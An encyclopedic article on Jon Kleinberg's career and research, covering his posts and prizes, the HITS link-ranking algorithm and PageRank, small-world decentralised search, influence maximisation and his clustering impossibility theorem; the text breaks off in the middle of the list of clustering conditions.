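# Jon Kleinberg: his career and research, from web search and networks to fairness and prediction

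## Who is Jon Kleinberg, and what posts, books and prizes make up his career?

Jon Kleinberg, born in Boston in 1971, is an American computer scientist. He is the Tisch University Professor in the computer science and information science departments at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. He became known in the late 1990s for HITS, a method for ranking web pages on a topic by the links between them, and then for theorems about how people who know only their own acquaintances can reach a distant stranger. Since the mid-2010s he has also studied how algorithms and people decide matters such as bail and hiring, often with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan.

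Much of this work relies on graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and links (also called edges) that each join two nodes. The nodes may stand for web pages and the links for hyperlinks, or the nodes for people and the links for friendships. A theorem about graphs holds whatever the nodes and links stand for, so a researcher who starts with telephone cables can later study friendships with most of the same tools.

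### Posts

Kleinberg earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Cornell in 1993, then a master's degree (1994) and a doctorate (1996) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The MacArthur Foundation (2005) lists two research positions at IBM, one in the Theory and Computation Group in 1995 and one in the Computer Science Principles and Methodologies Group in 1996–97. He joined the Cornell faculty in 1996, so the second IBM position overlapped with his Cornell post. From 1998 he was also a visiting faculty member at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California, a position he still held in 2005.

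Kleinberg most likely received his present title, Tisch University Professor, between late 2008 and 2011. Andrew and Ann Tisch gave Cornell $35 million in September 2008 to set up the professorships, which were meant to help the university attract and keep scholars, especially in mid-career (*Cornell Receives $35 Million Gift to Enhance University Faculty*, The Cornell Daily Sun, 2008). A separate Tisch chair, from 2002, is for professors close to retirement. Kleinberg held his title by November 2014, when *University Names Prof. Jon Kleinberg ’93 as Interim CIS Dean* (Jubas, 2014) used it, and had probably held it for some years by then. An undated biography at the bookseller Alibris, *Jon Kleinberg*, includes the title and his membership of the National Academy of Engineering, but not of the National Academy of Sciences, which elected him in 2011. That omission suggests the biography was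 written before the election.

In November 2014, when he was also chair of Cornell's Department of Information Science, provost Kent Fuchs made him interim dean of the Faculty of Computing and Information Science. He was to stand in for Haym Hirsh, who had gone on personal leave, until December 2015. Fuchs expected Kleinberg to spend the year mainly on hiring, Jubas reported. Outside Cornell, he has served on an advisory committee of the National Science Foundation and on the computer science board of the National Research Council, according to Edge's *Jon Kleinberg*.

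### The thesis

Michel Goemans supervised Kleinberg's doctoral thesis, *Approximation algorithms for disjoint paths problems* (1996). Given a graph and a list of pairs of nodes, the problem is to connect as many pairs as possible by paths, with no two paths sharing a link. Roughly the same rule applies to chip wiring and to networks where every call reserves bandwidth along its whole route.

The problem is easy to state but NP-hard. A fast method that solved it exactly on every input would also give fast exact methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody knows of one. The usual alternative is an approximation algorithm, a fast method with a proof of how far its answer can fall short of the best one, even when the best one is unknown. With a factor of 2, for instance, if the best solution connects 100 pairs, the method connects at least 50.

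The obvious approach is a greedy method that goes through the requests in order and gives each one a shortest free path, if any free path is left. Erlebach (2006), in *Approximation Algorithms for Edge-Disjoint Paths and Unsplittable Flow*, shows how badly this can perform. In one example, the graph is a single line of *n* nodes, and the first request is to connect the two ends. The greedy method grants it, which uses up every link and blocks the *n* − 1 other requests, each between neighbours. The best solution rejects the first request and grants all the others.

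Kleinberg's remedy in 1996 was to limit the length of the paths. His method grants a request only if there is a free path of at most *D* links. If every pair on the list starts out more than *D* links apart, it grants any one request and stops. The proof that this works is short. Let *m* be the number of links in the graph, *A* the number of requests that the method grants, and OPT the number in the best solution.

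Split the paths of the best solution into long ones, with at least *D* + 1 links, and short ones. The long paths share no links, so there can be at most *m*/(*D* + 1) of them. Now take a short path whose request the method turned down. It must run into some path that the method had already laid, because otherwise there would have been room for it. Each of the method's paths has at most *D* links, and each of those links lies on at most one path of the best solution, so each granted request can block at most *D* short paths. Count the granted request itself as well, and

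OPT ≤ *m*/(*D* + 1) + (*D* + 1) × *A*.

Since *A* is at least 1, OPT is at most (*m*/(*D* + 1) + *D* + 1) times *A*. As *D* increases, *m*/(*D* + 1) shrinks and *D* + 1 grows. The two are roughly equal when *D* + 1 is about √*m*, which makes the factor about 2√*m*.

On a graph with 10,000 links that factor is 200, so the guarantee is only half a percent of the best solution in the worst case. Erlebach reports that no fast method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly with *m* on arbitrary graphs with one-way links, assuming that NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly.

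Better guarantees require graphs with more structure, and the main results of the thesis concern such graphs. For the two-dimensional mesh, a grid in which each point is linked to its immediate neighbours, Kleinberg gave the first method with a constant-factor guarantee, meaning one that does not worsen as the grid grows. He also gave a method for the harder version in which requests arrive one at a time and the network must accept or refuse each immediately. Some of this work was joint with Éva Tardos. Together they proved a constant factor for a wider class of graphs that includes the mesh, where their own earlier guarantee, like that of Aumann and Rabani, had worsened with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

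### Two textbooks

Tardos became Kleinberg's colleague at Cornell, and together they wrote the first of his textbooks, *Algorithm Design* (2006), for undergraduates and beginning graduate students. Its core chapters are arranged by technique: greedy methods, divide and conquer, dynamic programming (which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones) and network flow. The book then covers problems that none of these techniques solve well, and what can still be done about them. The chapter on approximation includes the disjoint-paths problem.

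Unlike a catalogue of algorithms, the book spends much of its time on how to formulate a problem. Topics tend to open with a messy practical situation, and the reader has to find the clean mathematical problem in it before solving anything. The first chapter is about matching applicants to employers so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The authors work out what "stable" should mean there, give a procedure, and then prove that it always ends in a stable matching.

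*Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010), written with the Cornell economist David Easley, grew out of a Cornell course called Networks. The course was open to students from several departments, and the book requires no advanced mathematics. It examines how people connected in a network respond to one another, so it combines graph theory with game theory, the study of choices whose payoff depends on what others choose. It goes on to cover auctions, web search, fads, epidemics and voting.

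One of its examples shows why the authors wanted both halves. In it, 4,000 cars travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has one stretch that always takes 45 minutes and another that takes a minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers settle at 2,000 on each route, and every trip takes 65 minutes. Then somebody builds a shortcut between the midpoints of the two routes. It takes no time to cross, and it lets drivers use both traffic-dependent stretches and skip both 45-minute ones. Each driver does better by taking it, whatever the rest do, but once all 4,000 have switched, the trip takes 80 minutes. Predicting this requires both a map of the roads and some account of what drivers want.

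Easley and Kleinberg won the Lanchester Prize for the book. INFORMS, the American society for operations research, gives the prize for outstanding publications in its field. Kleinberg was still teaching Networks in 2014, when a student on the course told Jubas that Kleinberg could explain abstract ideas "in language that anybody can understand". The Simons Foundation's *Jon Kleinberg, Ph.D* describes both textbooks as widely used and part of his influence.

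### Honours

Kleinberg won his first large prize in 2005, a MacArthur Fellowship, which comes with no restrictions on how the money is spent. The MacArthur Foundation mentioned his work on subjects as distant as protein structure, but singled out his research on Web search and on "small worlds", the question of how short chains of acquaintances link distant people and how people find those chains.

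A year later, at 34, he received the Nevanlinna Prize. The International Mathematical Union, which also awards the Fields Medal, gave the prize every four years to a researcher under about 40 for mathematical work in the information sciences. The prize was named after Rolf Nevanlinna, a Finnish mathematician who chaired the committee for Finland's volunteers in the Waffen-SS during the Second World War. In 2018 the Union decided to drop his name, and the prize has been called the IMU Abacus Medal since 2022.

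In the citation, on the page *Rolf Nevanlinna Prize 2006*, the International Mathematical Union listed five contributions to what it called "the mathematical theory of the global information environment":

- the "hubs and authorities" algorithm, which is HITS
- methods for finding short chains in large social networks
- techniques for spotting bursts, the sudden surges of a topic in a stream of messages or news
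- models of how communities grow in social networks
- work on the theory of clustering, the sorting of data into groups of similar items

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, then gave Kleinberg its 2008 ACM-Infosys Foundation Award for his contributions to web search and his models of how information spreads through social networks. The award was worth $150,000 and intended for young researchers. It has also been renamed, and is now the ACM Prize in Computing. In the announcement, which KDnuggets reposted as *ACM / Infosys Foundation award to Kleinberg for Revolutionary Advances in Web Search* (2009), ACM president Wendy Hall called him "a founder and leader of social network analysis in computer science". The Simons Foundation, which has also funded him, similarly describes the algorithmic study of social networks as "a field that he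 can be said to have started".

The Technion in Haifa also gave Kleinberg the Harvey Prize in 2013 for his research on information networks. He received the 2014 Allen Newell Award from the ACM and the main American society for artificial intelligence, which give it for work that spans computer science or connects it to other disciplines.

In 2024, Kleinberg won the World Laureates Association Prize in computer science or mathematics. The prize was first given in 2022 and is funded by the venture capital firm HongShan. Each category is worth 10 million yuan, about $1.39 million. According to the citation in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Laureate prizes 2024 announced* (2024), he won for contributions "at the interface of computer science and social science", including leadership in social networks and algorithmic fairness.

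This citation has only social networks in common with the 2006 list. It omits bursts, clustering and web search, although the selection committee, led by the Berkeley computer scientist Michael I. Jordan, still mentioned the 1990s work on the Web when it gave its reasons. Some of the difference comes from the prizes themselves, since a committee that has to reward mathematics will naturally list algorithms and models. But fairness is a real addition, because Kleinberg's papers on it date from 2016 onwards. The credit has also shifted from particular results to "intellectual leadership" of whole fields, which is vaguer and harder to check.

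Kleinberg's remarks on the prize were closer to the second citation than to the first. He told the press conference that algorithms can do good or harm depending on how people design them, and that computer scientists have a responsibility to see that "the design choices we make lead to better outcomes for all people" (Lin, 2024, *Distinguished professors named WLA laureates*). He repeated the point almost word for word at the ceremony in Shanghai that October.

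The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Kleinberg in 2007, according to its page *Jon M. Kleinberg*. The National Academy of Engineering followed in February 2008, for his contributions to understanding "the World Wide Web and other complex networks", according to its release, reprinted in Physics Today as *National Academy of Engineering Elects 65 Members and Nine Foreign Associates* (2008). The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 2011. The American Philosophical Society (2024), which generally elects fewer than thirty American residents a year across all fields, chose him for its class in the mathematical and physical sciences. He has also held Packard, Simons, Sloan and Vannevar Bush research fellowships, according to the Jio Institute's *Dr. Jon Kleinberg*.

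## What did Kleinberg develop at IBM Almaden, and how does it work?

Kleinberg developed HITS (Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search) largely at IBM's Almaden laboratory, while on leave from Cornell. For a broad topic, HITS produces two short lists of web pages: authorities, which are the best sources on the topic, and hubs, which link to many of them.

### The problem in 1997

Search engines such as AltaVista mostly matched words. Few pages answered a narrow question, so the difficulty was finding one. On a broad topic, far more pages were relevant than anyone could read. Kleinberg called this the Abundance Problem in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*. The word "java" alone appeared on more than two million pages.

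The words on a page were a poor guide to which pages were best. Over a million pages contained the word "Harvard", and the university's home page was not the one that used it most. Yahoo!, Excite and AltaVista did not call themselves search engines on their pages, so a search for "search engines" could easily miss all three.

Kleinberg's way around this was to use the links that other people had put on their pages. He argued that links contain "a considerable amount of latent human judgment", because someone who links to a page has to some extent vouched for it. Many links are only menu buttons or advertisements, so the method needs a large number of links for the real endorsements to stand out. Ranking the pages that contain the query by how many links they receive does not work, because a heavily linked page like Yahoo! would then rank high for any query whose words it happened to contain.

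### The steps

HITS works as follows, with the settings that Kleinberg used:

1. Send the query to a text-based search engine and keep the top 200 results.
2. Add every page that these 200 link to, and up to 50 of the pages that link to each of them. This usually gives between 1,000 and 5,000 pages.
3. Delete all links between pages on the same site, since most of them are there for navigation.
4. Give every page an authority score and a hub score, all starting at 1. Then set each page's authority score to the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and each page's hub score to the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. Shrink all the scores to a standard size and repeat.

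The second step adds pages that lack the query words. Yahoo! may not contain the phrase "search engines", but at least one of 200 pages that do contain it probably links to Yahoo!. The step also supplies most of the links. Among the 200 results for "java", Kleinberg found only 15 links between different sites, out of a possible 39,800. He set the limit of 50 because some pages had several hundred thousand links pointing to them.

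After the first step, HITS ignores the text of the pages altogether.

### Why the scores settle

The definitions are circular, since good hubs are pages that link to good authorities, and good authorities are pages that good hubs link to. A small example shows how repeating the calculation resolves this circularity. Suppose two hubs each link to pages A and B, and three unrelated pages each link only to C. Counting links ranks C first, with three links, while A and B have two each.

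The first round of HITS agrees: A scores 2 and C scores 3. But each hub now gets credit for both A and B, so its hub score is 2 + 2 = 4, while each page that links to C has a hub score of 3. In the second round A therefore gets 4 + 4 = 8 and C gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. In the third, A gets 32 and C gets 27, so A has overtaken C, and so has B, whose score always equals A's. (These are the scores before any shrinking.)

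After that, each round multiplies A's score by 4 and C's by 3, so the gap keeps widening. By round 20, A's score is about 158 times C's. In Kleinberg's experiments, 20 rounds were nearly always enough for the set of top pages to stop changing.

HITS works in much the same way for thousands of pages. Each round multiplies the list of scores by a fixed table of numbers. Some patterns of scores, called eigenvectors, keep their shape when multiplied and only grow, each by its own factor, called an eigenvalue. After enough rounds, the pattern with the largest factor, the principal eigenvector, becomes much larger than the others.

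In symbols, let *L* be a table with a row and a column for every page, containing a 1 where the row's page links to the column's page and a 0 elsewhere. Let *L*ᵀ be the same table with rows and columns swapped. If *x* is the list of authority scores and *y* the list of hub scores, the two updates are

*x* ← *L*ᵀ*y* and *y* ← *Lx*.

Substituting one update into the other shows that each full round multiplies *x* by *L*ᵀ*L* and *y* by *LL*ᵀ. The authority scores therefore converge to the principal eigenvector of *L*ᵀ*L*, and the hub scores to that of *LL*ᵀ. (Kleinberg calls the table A, so his theorem is about AᵀA and AAᵀ.) For any two pages, the entry in *L*ᵀ*L* is the number of pages that link to both, which is why HITS favours pages that share hubs. In the example, the two largest eigenvalues of *L*ᵀ*L* are 4 and 3, the growth factors for A and C. Kleinberg's proof assumes that the largest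 eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second largest.

The other eigenvectors are useful too, because they often pick out separate groups of pages. For "jaguar", the strongest groups were about an Atari games console, a football team and a make of car. For "abortion", one eigenvector had pro-choice pages at one end and pro-life pages at the other, although HITS had not used their text. Kleinberg chose these groups by hand from the first few eigenvectors, though, and a working search engine would have needed a way to choose them automatically.

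### Did it find good pages?

For "java", Kleinberg first ranked the pages from step 2 by the number of links pointing to them. The top two were good results: Gamelan, a directory of Java resources, and Sun's Java home page. But Amazon's bookshop and advertisements for Caribbean holidays also ranked near the top. HITS kept the first two and replaced the others with a guide for Java developers, a list of Java books and a newsgroup's answers to common questions. Many pages linked to the holiday advertisements, but few of those pages also linked to Java sites.

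For the query "Gates", the top three authorities were the site for Bill Gates's book *The Road Ahead*, Microsoft's home page and a page about Gates on Microsoft's site. Only the book's site was among AltaVista's top 200 results, at number 123.

Kleinberg picked these examples himself, and he thought their quality could partly be judged just by looking at them. A fairer test used Clever, a prototype search engine that he built around HITS with Soumen Chakrabarti, Prabhakar Raghavan and others, most of them at IBM. The team compared it with AltaVista and with Yahoo!, whose staff at the time compiled lists of good sites by hand. For each of 26 broad topics, the researchers mixed Clever's top five hubs and top five authorities with pages from the other two services. They asked 37 users, none of them experts on the topics, to rate the pages as "bad", "fair", "good" or "fantastic" without knowing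 which service had supplied them.

The users gave 1,369 ratings. Clever scored higher than Yahoo! on about 50% of the topics, the two were statistically tied on 31%, and Yahoo! scored higher on 19%. AltaVista did not come first on any topic.

That is a good result for an automatic system against paid editors, but it is not a test of pure HITS, because Clever also used text. For instance, it gave a link more weight when the query words appeared near it. Kleinberg warned against treating the study as a direct evaluation of the link method. Hiding the source of each page also meant hiding Yahoo!'s one-line descriptions of sites, which provide much of a hand-made list's value. In an earlier study that kept the descriptions, Yahoo! beat an early version of Clever, although the team's paper, *Automatic resource compilation by analyzing hyperlink structure and associated text* (1998), described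 the loss in quality as "not significant".

### HITS and PageRank

At Stanford, Sergey Brin and Larry Page were also ranking pages by links. Their method, PageRank, models a surfer who clicks on links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. Pages that the surfer visits more often get higher scores. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, gave the formula

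PR(*P*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × (sum of PR(*T*)/C(*T*) over all pages *T* that link to *P*),

where C(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, and *d*, usually 0.85, sets how often the surfer follows a link instead of jumping.

PageRank gives each page one score, whatever the query. Brin and Page could compute the scores for 26 million pages in advance in a few hours, then use them to help order the pages that matched a query. HITS computes new scores for every query, and gives each page two.

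The two methods rank A, B and C differently. Nothing links to the five linking pages, so each has a PageRank of 0.15. Each hub divides its contribution between A and B, so A has a PageRank of about 0.28. The three pages that link to C link to nothing else, so C has about 0.53. In PageRank, linking to good pages doesn't raise a page's own score, so a useful list of links scores low if few people link to it.

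In *Hubs, Authorities, and Communities*, Kleinberg (1999) argued that the Web needs hubs because its leading sites are often competitors. Companies running rival search engines did not want to send users to one another, but lists, many by obscure authors, connected the sites by linking to them all. Google dealt differently with words missing from a page, by indexing the text of each link under the page it led to. A page could then match a query through words other people had used about it.

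Page could not have got the idea for PageRank from Kleinberg's research report on HITS, although HITS is commonly claimed to have been the model. KDnuggets (2007) said more mildly that some people credit Kleinberg's work as one of the inspirations. Page's patent, *Method for Node Ranking in a Linked Database* (2001), goes back to a provisional application of 10 January 1997. IBM issued Kleinberg's report that May, and the first conference version followed in January 1998. Kleinberg may well have had the idea for HITS earlier, since the Clever team traced its work back to about 1996.

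The papers do not support the claim either. In the conference version of his paper, Kleinberg cited a 1997 working paper by Page and described PageRank as a separate method that gives each page a "universal" rank. Brin and Page mentioned Kleinberg only in a list of recent work on using links and other features of hypertext, and presented PageRank as an extension of counting citations.

HITS and PageRank share an idea that predates both. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin proposed ranking scientific journals on the principle that a journal is influential if influential journals cite it. Kleinberg discussed their work at length and regarded PageRank as a close relative of it. HITS and PageRank are better described as independent developments of this kind of citation analysis, with hubs as Kleinberg's main addition.

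### Limits

HITS finds the most densely linked group among the pages it has collected, and on a narrow topic that group may be about something broader. When Kleinberg searched for "WWW conferences", the top authorities were general guides to the Web, and pages about the conferences appeared in the eleventh of the weaker eigenvectors. For Fallingwater, a house by Frank Lloyd Wright, Clever sometimes returned pages about American architecture in general. A hub that covers several subjects can also pull results off topic, as when a chemist's home page links to chemistry sites and to her hobbies. Giving more weight to links that had the query words nearby reduced the problem. New pages have had little time to attract links, and Science News (1998) noted that the method did not pick up fresh content.

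The method was also slow, because Kleinberg had no copy of the Web and had to fetch hundreds or thousands of pages for each query. Fetching them took longer than the calculation. He thought people might be willing to wait minutes for much better results. In *Hypersearching the Web* (1999), Chakrabarti, Dom and colleagues conceded that Google's approach allowed faster responses.

HITS is also easy to manipulate, because a page's hub score depends on its outgoing links, which its author controls. Suppose a spammer adds one page to the earlier example, with links to A, B and the spammer's own site. Linking to A and B makes the new page the best hub, and it passes that score on to the spammer's site. In the second round the site has 7 points against C's 9. In the third it has 45 against 27, even though it has only one incoming link and C has three. The fake hub must first get into the collection,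 which it can do by matching the query or by linking to one of the top 200 results. Kleinberg suggested letting only four to eight pages from any one site count towards a given page, but this doesn't stop a spammer who owns several sites.

Small changes made in good faith can matter just as much. If two more people link to C, its growth factor becomes 5, compared with 4 for A and B. C then takes first place, and the scores of A and B shrink towards zero. *Stable Algorithms for Link Analysis*, by Ng, Zheng and Jordan, examines how consistent the results from HITS and PageRank are under such changes.

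### What became of the method

IBM patented HITS, with Kleinberg as the sole inventor (*Method and system for identifying authoritative information resources in an environment*, 2000). Clever was still a prototype in 1999, while PageRank became the basis of Google.

The pattern of hubs and authorities was useful for exploring the Web as well as searching it. The Clever team searched an old copy of the Web for cases where three pages all linked to the same three others, and found about 130,000. They inspected about 400 of these, and fewer than 5% lacked an obvious common topic. One group of people kept track of Australian fire brigades, and another kept track of Turkish student organisations in the United States. Yahoo!'s directory omitted about a quarter of the groups.

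In 2002 Taher Haveliwala proposed a version of PageRank that also made a page's importance depend on the topic, using a separate set of scores for each of several topics. Much of the computation could still be done in advance, which HITS did not allow. IW3C2 (2024), the committee that runs the main research conference on the Web, gave his paper its Test of Time award.

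## What did Kleinberg prove about networks and clustering?

Kleinberg's theorem about reaching a distant stranger grew out of an experiment from the 1960s. The psychologist Stanley Milgram gave people in Nebraska and elsewhere a letter for a man near Boston and told them his name, address and occupation. They could send it only to somebody they knew on first-name terms, who then had to do the same. The letters that arrived took about six steps, which is where the phrase "six degrees of separation" comes from. Roughly a third of the letters arrived, according to *The Small-World Phenomenon*, a chapter of Easley and Kleinberg's textbook (2010), while the lecture slides *Small-world networks* (2020) give 20% of 296 senders.

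Milgram's findings were usually taken to show that short chains of acquaintances exist. Later data support this. Among the 240 million people in *Geospatial Structure of a Planetary-Scale Social Network*, the shortest chains averaged 6.6 links. In his 2000 conference paper, *The Small-World Phenomenon*, Kleinberg pointed out that Milgram had also discovered that people could find short chains without a map of the network.

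The existence of short chains between people doesn't mean that people can find them. Easley and Kleinberg imagine a social network whose members know one another only by nine-digit numbers. Short chains might lead to user 482285204, but someone trying to reach that user would have no idea which friend to try.

### A grid with a few distant contacts

In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz explained why short chains of acquaintances exist even though people's friends tend to know one another. They placed points on a ring, linked each to its nearest neighbours, and added a few links between points chosen at random. The local links keep the network clustered, while the random ones act as shortcuts, and even a few shortcuts are enough to connect everyone by short chains. But Watts and Strogatz did not explain how people could find these chains.

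Kleinberg made the chance of a shortcut depend on distance. In his model, *n*² people live on a square grid with *n* people along each side. Everyone knows their immediate neighbours and has a fixed number of long-range contacts, possibly just one. The chance that a given person *d* grid steps away is such a contact is proportional to *d*⁻ʳ. At *r* = 0 distance makes no difference, as with Watts and Strogatz's shortcuts. As *r* increases, long-range contacts tend to live closer.

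Whoever holds the message knows the layout of the grid, where the target lives, and the contacts of everybody who has held the message so far. The holder does not know anyone else's long-range contacts. Kleinberg asked how many steps a message needs on average, between a random sender and a random target, under the best possible forwarding rule. Apart from constant factors, his answers were:

| Exponent *r* | Average number of steps |
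|---|---|
| 0 | at least *n*^(2/3) |
| between 0 and 2 | at least *n*^((2 − *r*)/3) |
| exactly 2 | at most (log *n*)² |
| above 2 | at least *n*^((*r* − 2)/(*r* − 1)) |

Widening the grid from a thousand people a side to a million multiplies (log *n*)² by only four, but *n*^(2/3) by a hundred. Even at *r* = 0, every pair of people is connected by a chain whose length is at most some fixed power of log *n*, but people with only local knowledge cannot find these chains.

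### Why the exponent has to be 2

Consider the people whose distance from one person is between *d* and 2*d*. If *d* doubles, this ring holds about four times as many people, because area grows with the square of distance. When *r* = 2, each of them is also about a quarter as likely to be a contact, so every ring gets about the same share of long-range links. In *The Small-World Phenomenon and Decentralized Search*, Kleinberg (2004) wrote that a contact is about as likely to be 1 to 10 steps away as 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000. If *r* is smaller, too many links overshoot the target once the message is near it, and if *r* is larger, too few links go far.

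The forwarding rule that achieves (log *n*)² is the obvious greedy one, in which each person passes the message to whichever contact lives closest to the target. Its speed depends on how likely a message at distance *D* from the target is to at least halve that distance in the next step.

About *D*²/2 people live within *D*/2 of the target, all within 1.5*D* of the holder. The chance that a given person among them is the holder's long-range contact is therefore at least 1/(1.5*D*)², divided by a total that makes all the chances add up to 1. Multiplying by the number of people cancels *D*², so the chance of halving the distance doesn't depend on how far the message has left to go.

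The number of steps needed to halve the message's distance to its target depends on that total. At most 4*d* people live at distance exactly *d*, and each contributes 1/*d*², so the total is at most 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows like log *n*. The greedy rule brings the message closer at every step, so it never returns to an earlier holder, and each new holder offers a fresh chance of halving the distance. A halving therefore takes about log *n* steps on average. The message needs only about log *n* halvings to arrive, so delivery takes about (log *n*)² steps on average.

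The bound for *r* = 0 comes from drawing a zone of radius *n*^(2/3) around the target. The zone contains about *n*^(4/3) of the *n*² people, so a random contact lies in it with probability about *n*^(−2/3). The message therefore passes through about *n*^(2/3) holders before one of them has a contact there. Without such a contact, the message has to cross the zone from neighbour to neighbour, which also takes about *n*^(2/3) steps.

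Kleinberg's theorem limits only decentralised search, in which each person holding the message has local knowledge of the network. The MacArthur Foundation's description of it as a proof that "no algorithm can find the shortest path in networks with short, random connections" is therefore wrong as it stands. Anyone with a full map can easily find the shortest chain by listing the sender's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, and so on until they reach the target. The description also understates the theorem, which rules out finding any chain nearly as short as those that exist. And at *r* = 0, decentralised search has trouble because the shortcuts ignore distance, not because they are short.

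A real network need not suffer a sharp penalty for missing the exponent 2. Easley and Kleinberg report simulations on a grid of 400 million people in which exponents from 1.5 to 2 did about equally well, and the best was slightly below 2. This is consistent with the theorem. Such a grid has *n* = 20,000 people a side, so the lower bound at *r* = 1.5 is *n*^(1/6), or only about 5 before the constant factor. The exponent 2 becomes clearly better only as the network becomes enormous.

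### Do real friendships look like this?

If people lived on an even grid and their friendships were ideal for search, the chance of friendship would fall with the square of distance. Liben-Nowell, Novak and colleagues (2005), in *Geographic Routing in Social Networks*, checked this on LiveJournal, a blogging site whose users listed their friends and home towns. They located 495,836 users in the continental United States, who listed about eight friends each.

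They first simulated Milgram's experiment. Each holder passed the message to the friend living closest to the target, and gave up if no friend lived closer than the holder did. In 500,000 trials, about 13% of the messages reached the target's city, in just over four steps on average. When a stuck holder could pass the message to a random user in the same city, 80% arrived, with a median of 12 steps. This task was easier than Milgram's because messages only had to reach the target's city, which had about 1,300 users on average, and not the target. But the simulation also shows how far a message can get when holders use only geography and have only eight friends to choose from.

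About a third of the friendships seemed unrelated to distance, and among the rest the chance of friendship fell roughly as 1/*d* instead of 1/*d*². Under Kleinberg's theorem, search with this exponent should be slow on an even grid.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the grid's even spacing. Two people living 500 metres apart are probably next-door neighbours in rural Iowa, but in Manhattan 10,000 people may live between them. So the team replaced distance with rank, the number of people who live closer to you than a given person does, and made the chance of friendship proportional to 1/rank. On an even grid, the number of people closer than distance *d* grows like *d*², so this is equivalent to Kleinberg's inverse-square rule. The team proved that with rank-based friendship the greedy rule reaches a random target's city in at most about (log *n*)³ steps on average,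 where *n* is now the total population. This holds however unevenly people are spread, as long as no square of the map is empty.

Kleinberg had already extended his model beyond the grid in *Small-World Phenomena and the Dynamics of Information* (2001). There, the chance of a link between two people depends on the smallest group they share, such as a town or a profession. Search is fast when that chance is inversely proportional to the group's size, provided that the groups nest and overlap fairly regularly and people have enough contacts.

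On LiveJournal, the probability of friendship was inversely proportional to rank raised to a power of about 1.15 to 1.2, near the ideal of 1. The exponent was close to 1 for the East and West Coasts taken separately, but for the whole country it rose to 1.25 or 1.3 once the team subtracted the friendships unrelated to distance. Backstrom, Sun and Marlow (2010), in *Find Me If You Can*, found an exponent of 0.95 on Facebook, using 2.9 million American users with known home addresses and 30.6 million friendships between them. Measuring by rank did not remove every difference between places, since people in dense areas still had more distant friends than people elsewhere. The Facebook team did not simulate message-passing, so their result supports the pattern of links but is not direct evidence about search.

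The close fit is surprising because nobody chooses friends with letter-forwarding in mind. Easley and Kleinberg call the reason for it an open problem. They mention a model by Oskar Sandberg in which a network rewires itself as people search it and gradually approaches the ideal pattern.

They also admit that a model based on distance leaves out social status. In the largest repeat of Milgram's experiment at the time, run by email with 18 targets, few chains reached their target. Professors and journalists were the easiest to reach, and low-status targets were the hardest. Engineers could avoid this difficulty by building the links themselves, and Kleinberg wrote in a 2004 article that such links had proved useful in peer-to-peer file-sharing systems, where computers have to find files without a central index.

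### Whom to tell first

Suppose a company can give free samples to *k* people and hopes they will persuade others, who will persuade others in turn. Which *k* people should it choose? Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson had posed this problem. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) gave the first fast method with a guarantee for two standard models of how ideas spread.

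In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each contact, with a fixed probability of success. In the linear threshold model, some contacts carry more weight than others, and a person adopts once the total weight of the contacts who have adopted reaches a threshold set at random for that person.

Finding the best *k* people is NP-hard in both models. The greedy method first picks the person who would produce the largest spread alone, then repeatedly adds whoever would increase the spread most.

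In a small example, the company can choose two people from Ann, Ben and Cath, and persuasion always succeeds. Ann would persuade customers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Ben would persuade 1, 2 and 3, and Cath would persuade 4, 5 and 6. Ann produces five adopters, counting herself, so the greedy method chooses her first. Ben then adds only himself and customer 3, for a total of seven. Choosing Ben and Cath would have produced eight.

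Ben adds four adopters on his own but only two once Ann has been chosen. The guarantee depends on this property of diminishing returns. A person never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one contained in it. To prove this for the cascade model, Kempe and colleagues imagined tossing the coin for every link in advance and keeping only the links where persuasion would succeed. The idea then reaches everyone connected to the chosen people by the remaining links. A newcomer adds only the people the others don't already reach, and that number never rises as the group grows. Averaging over all possible outcomes of the coin tosses preserves the property.

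The proof of the guarantee tracks the gap between the current spread and the best possible one. Adding all *k* people from the best solution would close the gap, so at least one of them must close 1/*k* of it alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *k* choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the best spread, which is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 63% of the best spread. With two choices the figure is 75%, and in the example it got seven out of eight. The general argument dates from the 1970s, and the new part was the proof that influence has diminishing returns. In practice the guarantee is very slightly weaker, because the method has to estimate each spread by simulation.

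Kempe and colleagues tested the method on a real network of 10,748 physicists, linked by the papers they had written together. They simulated the spread, using strengths of influence they had assumed. In the threshold model, the method reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Well-connected people often know one another, so targeting all of them wastes samples.

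The guarantee also fails if everybody has a known, fixed threshold. When a person adopts only after two friends have, the first friend has no effect and the second triggers the adoption, so returns increase. Kempe and colleagues showed that for such models no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread, unless NP-hard problems can be solved fast. A marketer who wants the 63% guarantee therefore needs reason to think that customers behave like one of the models it covers.

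### Three conditions for clustering

The many methods for clustering data often disagree about the groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can meet three conditions that each look reasonable. (His later impossibility theorem about fairness has the same form.) The method receives the distances between points and must return a grouping. The conditions are:

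- **Scale invariance:** measuring in miles instead of kilometres does not change the groups.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** moving points in the same group closer together, and points in different groups further apart, does not change the groups.

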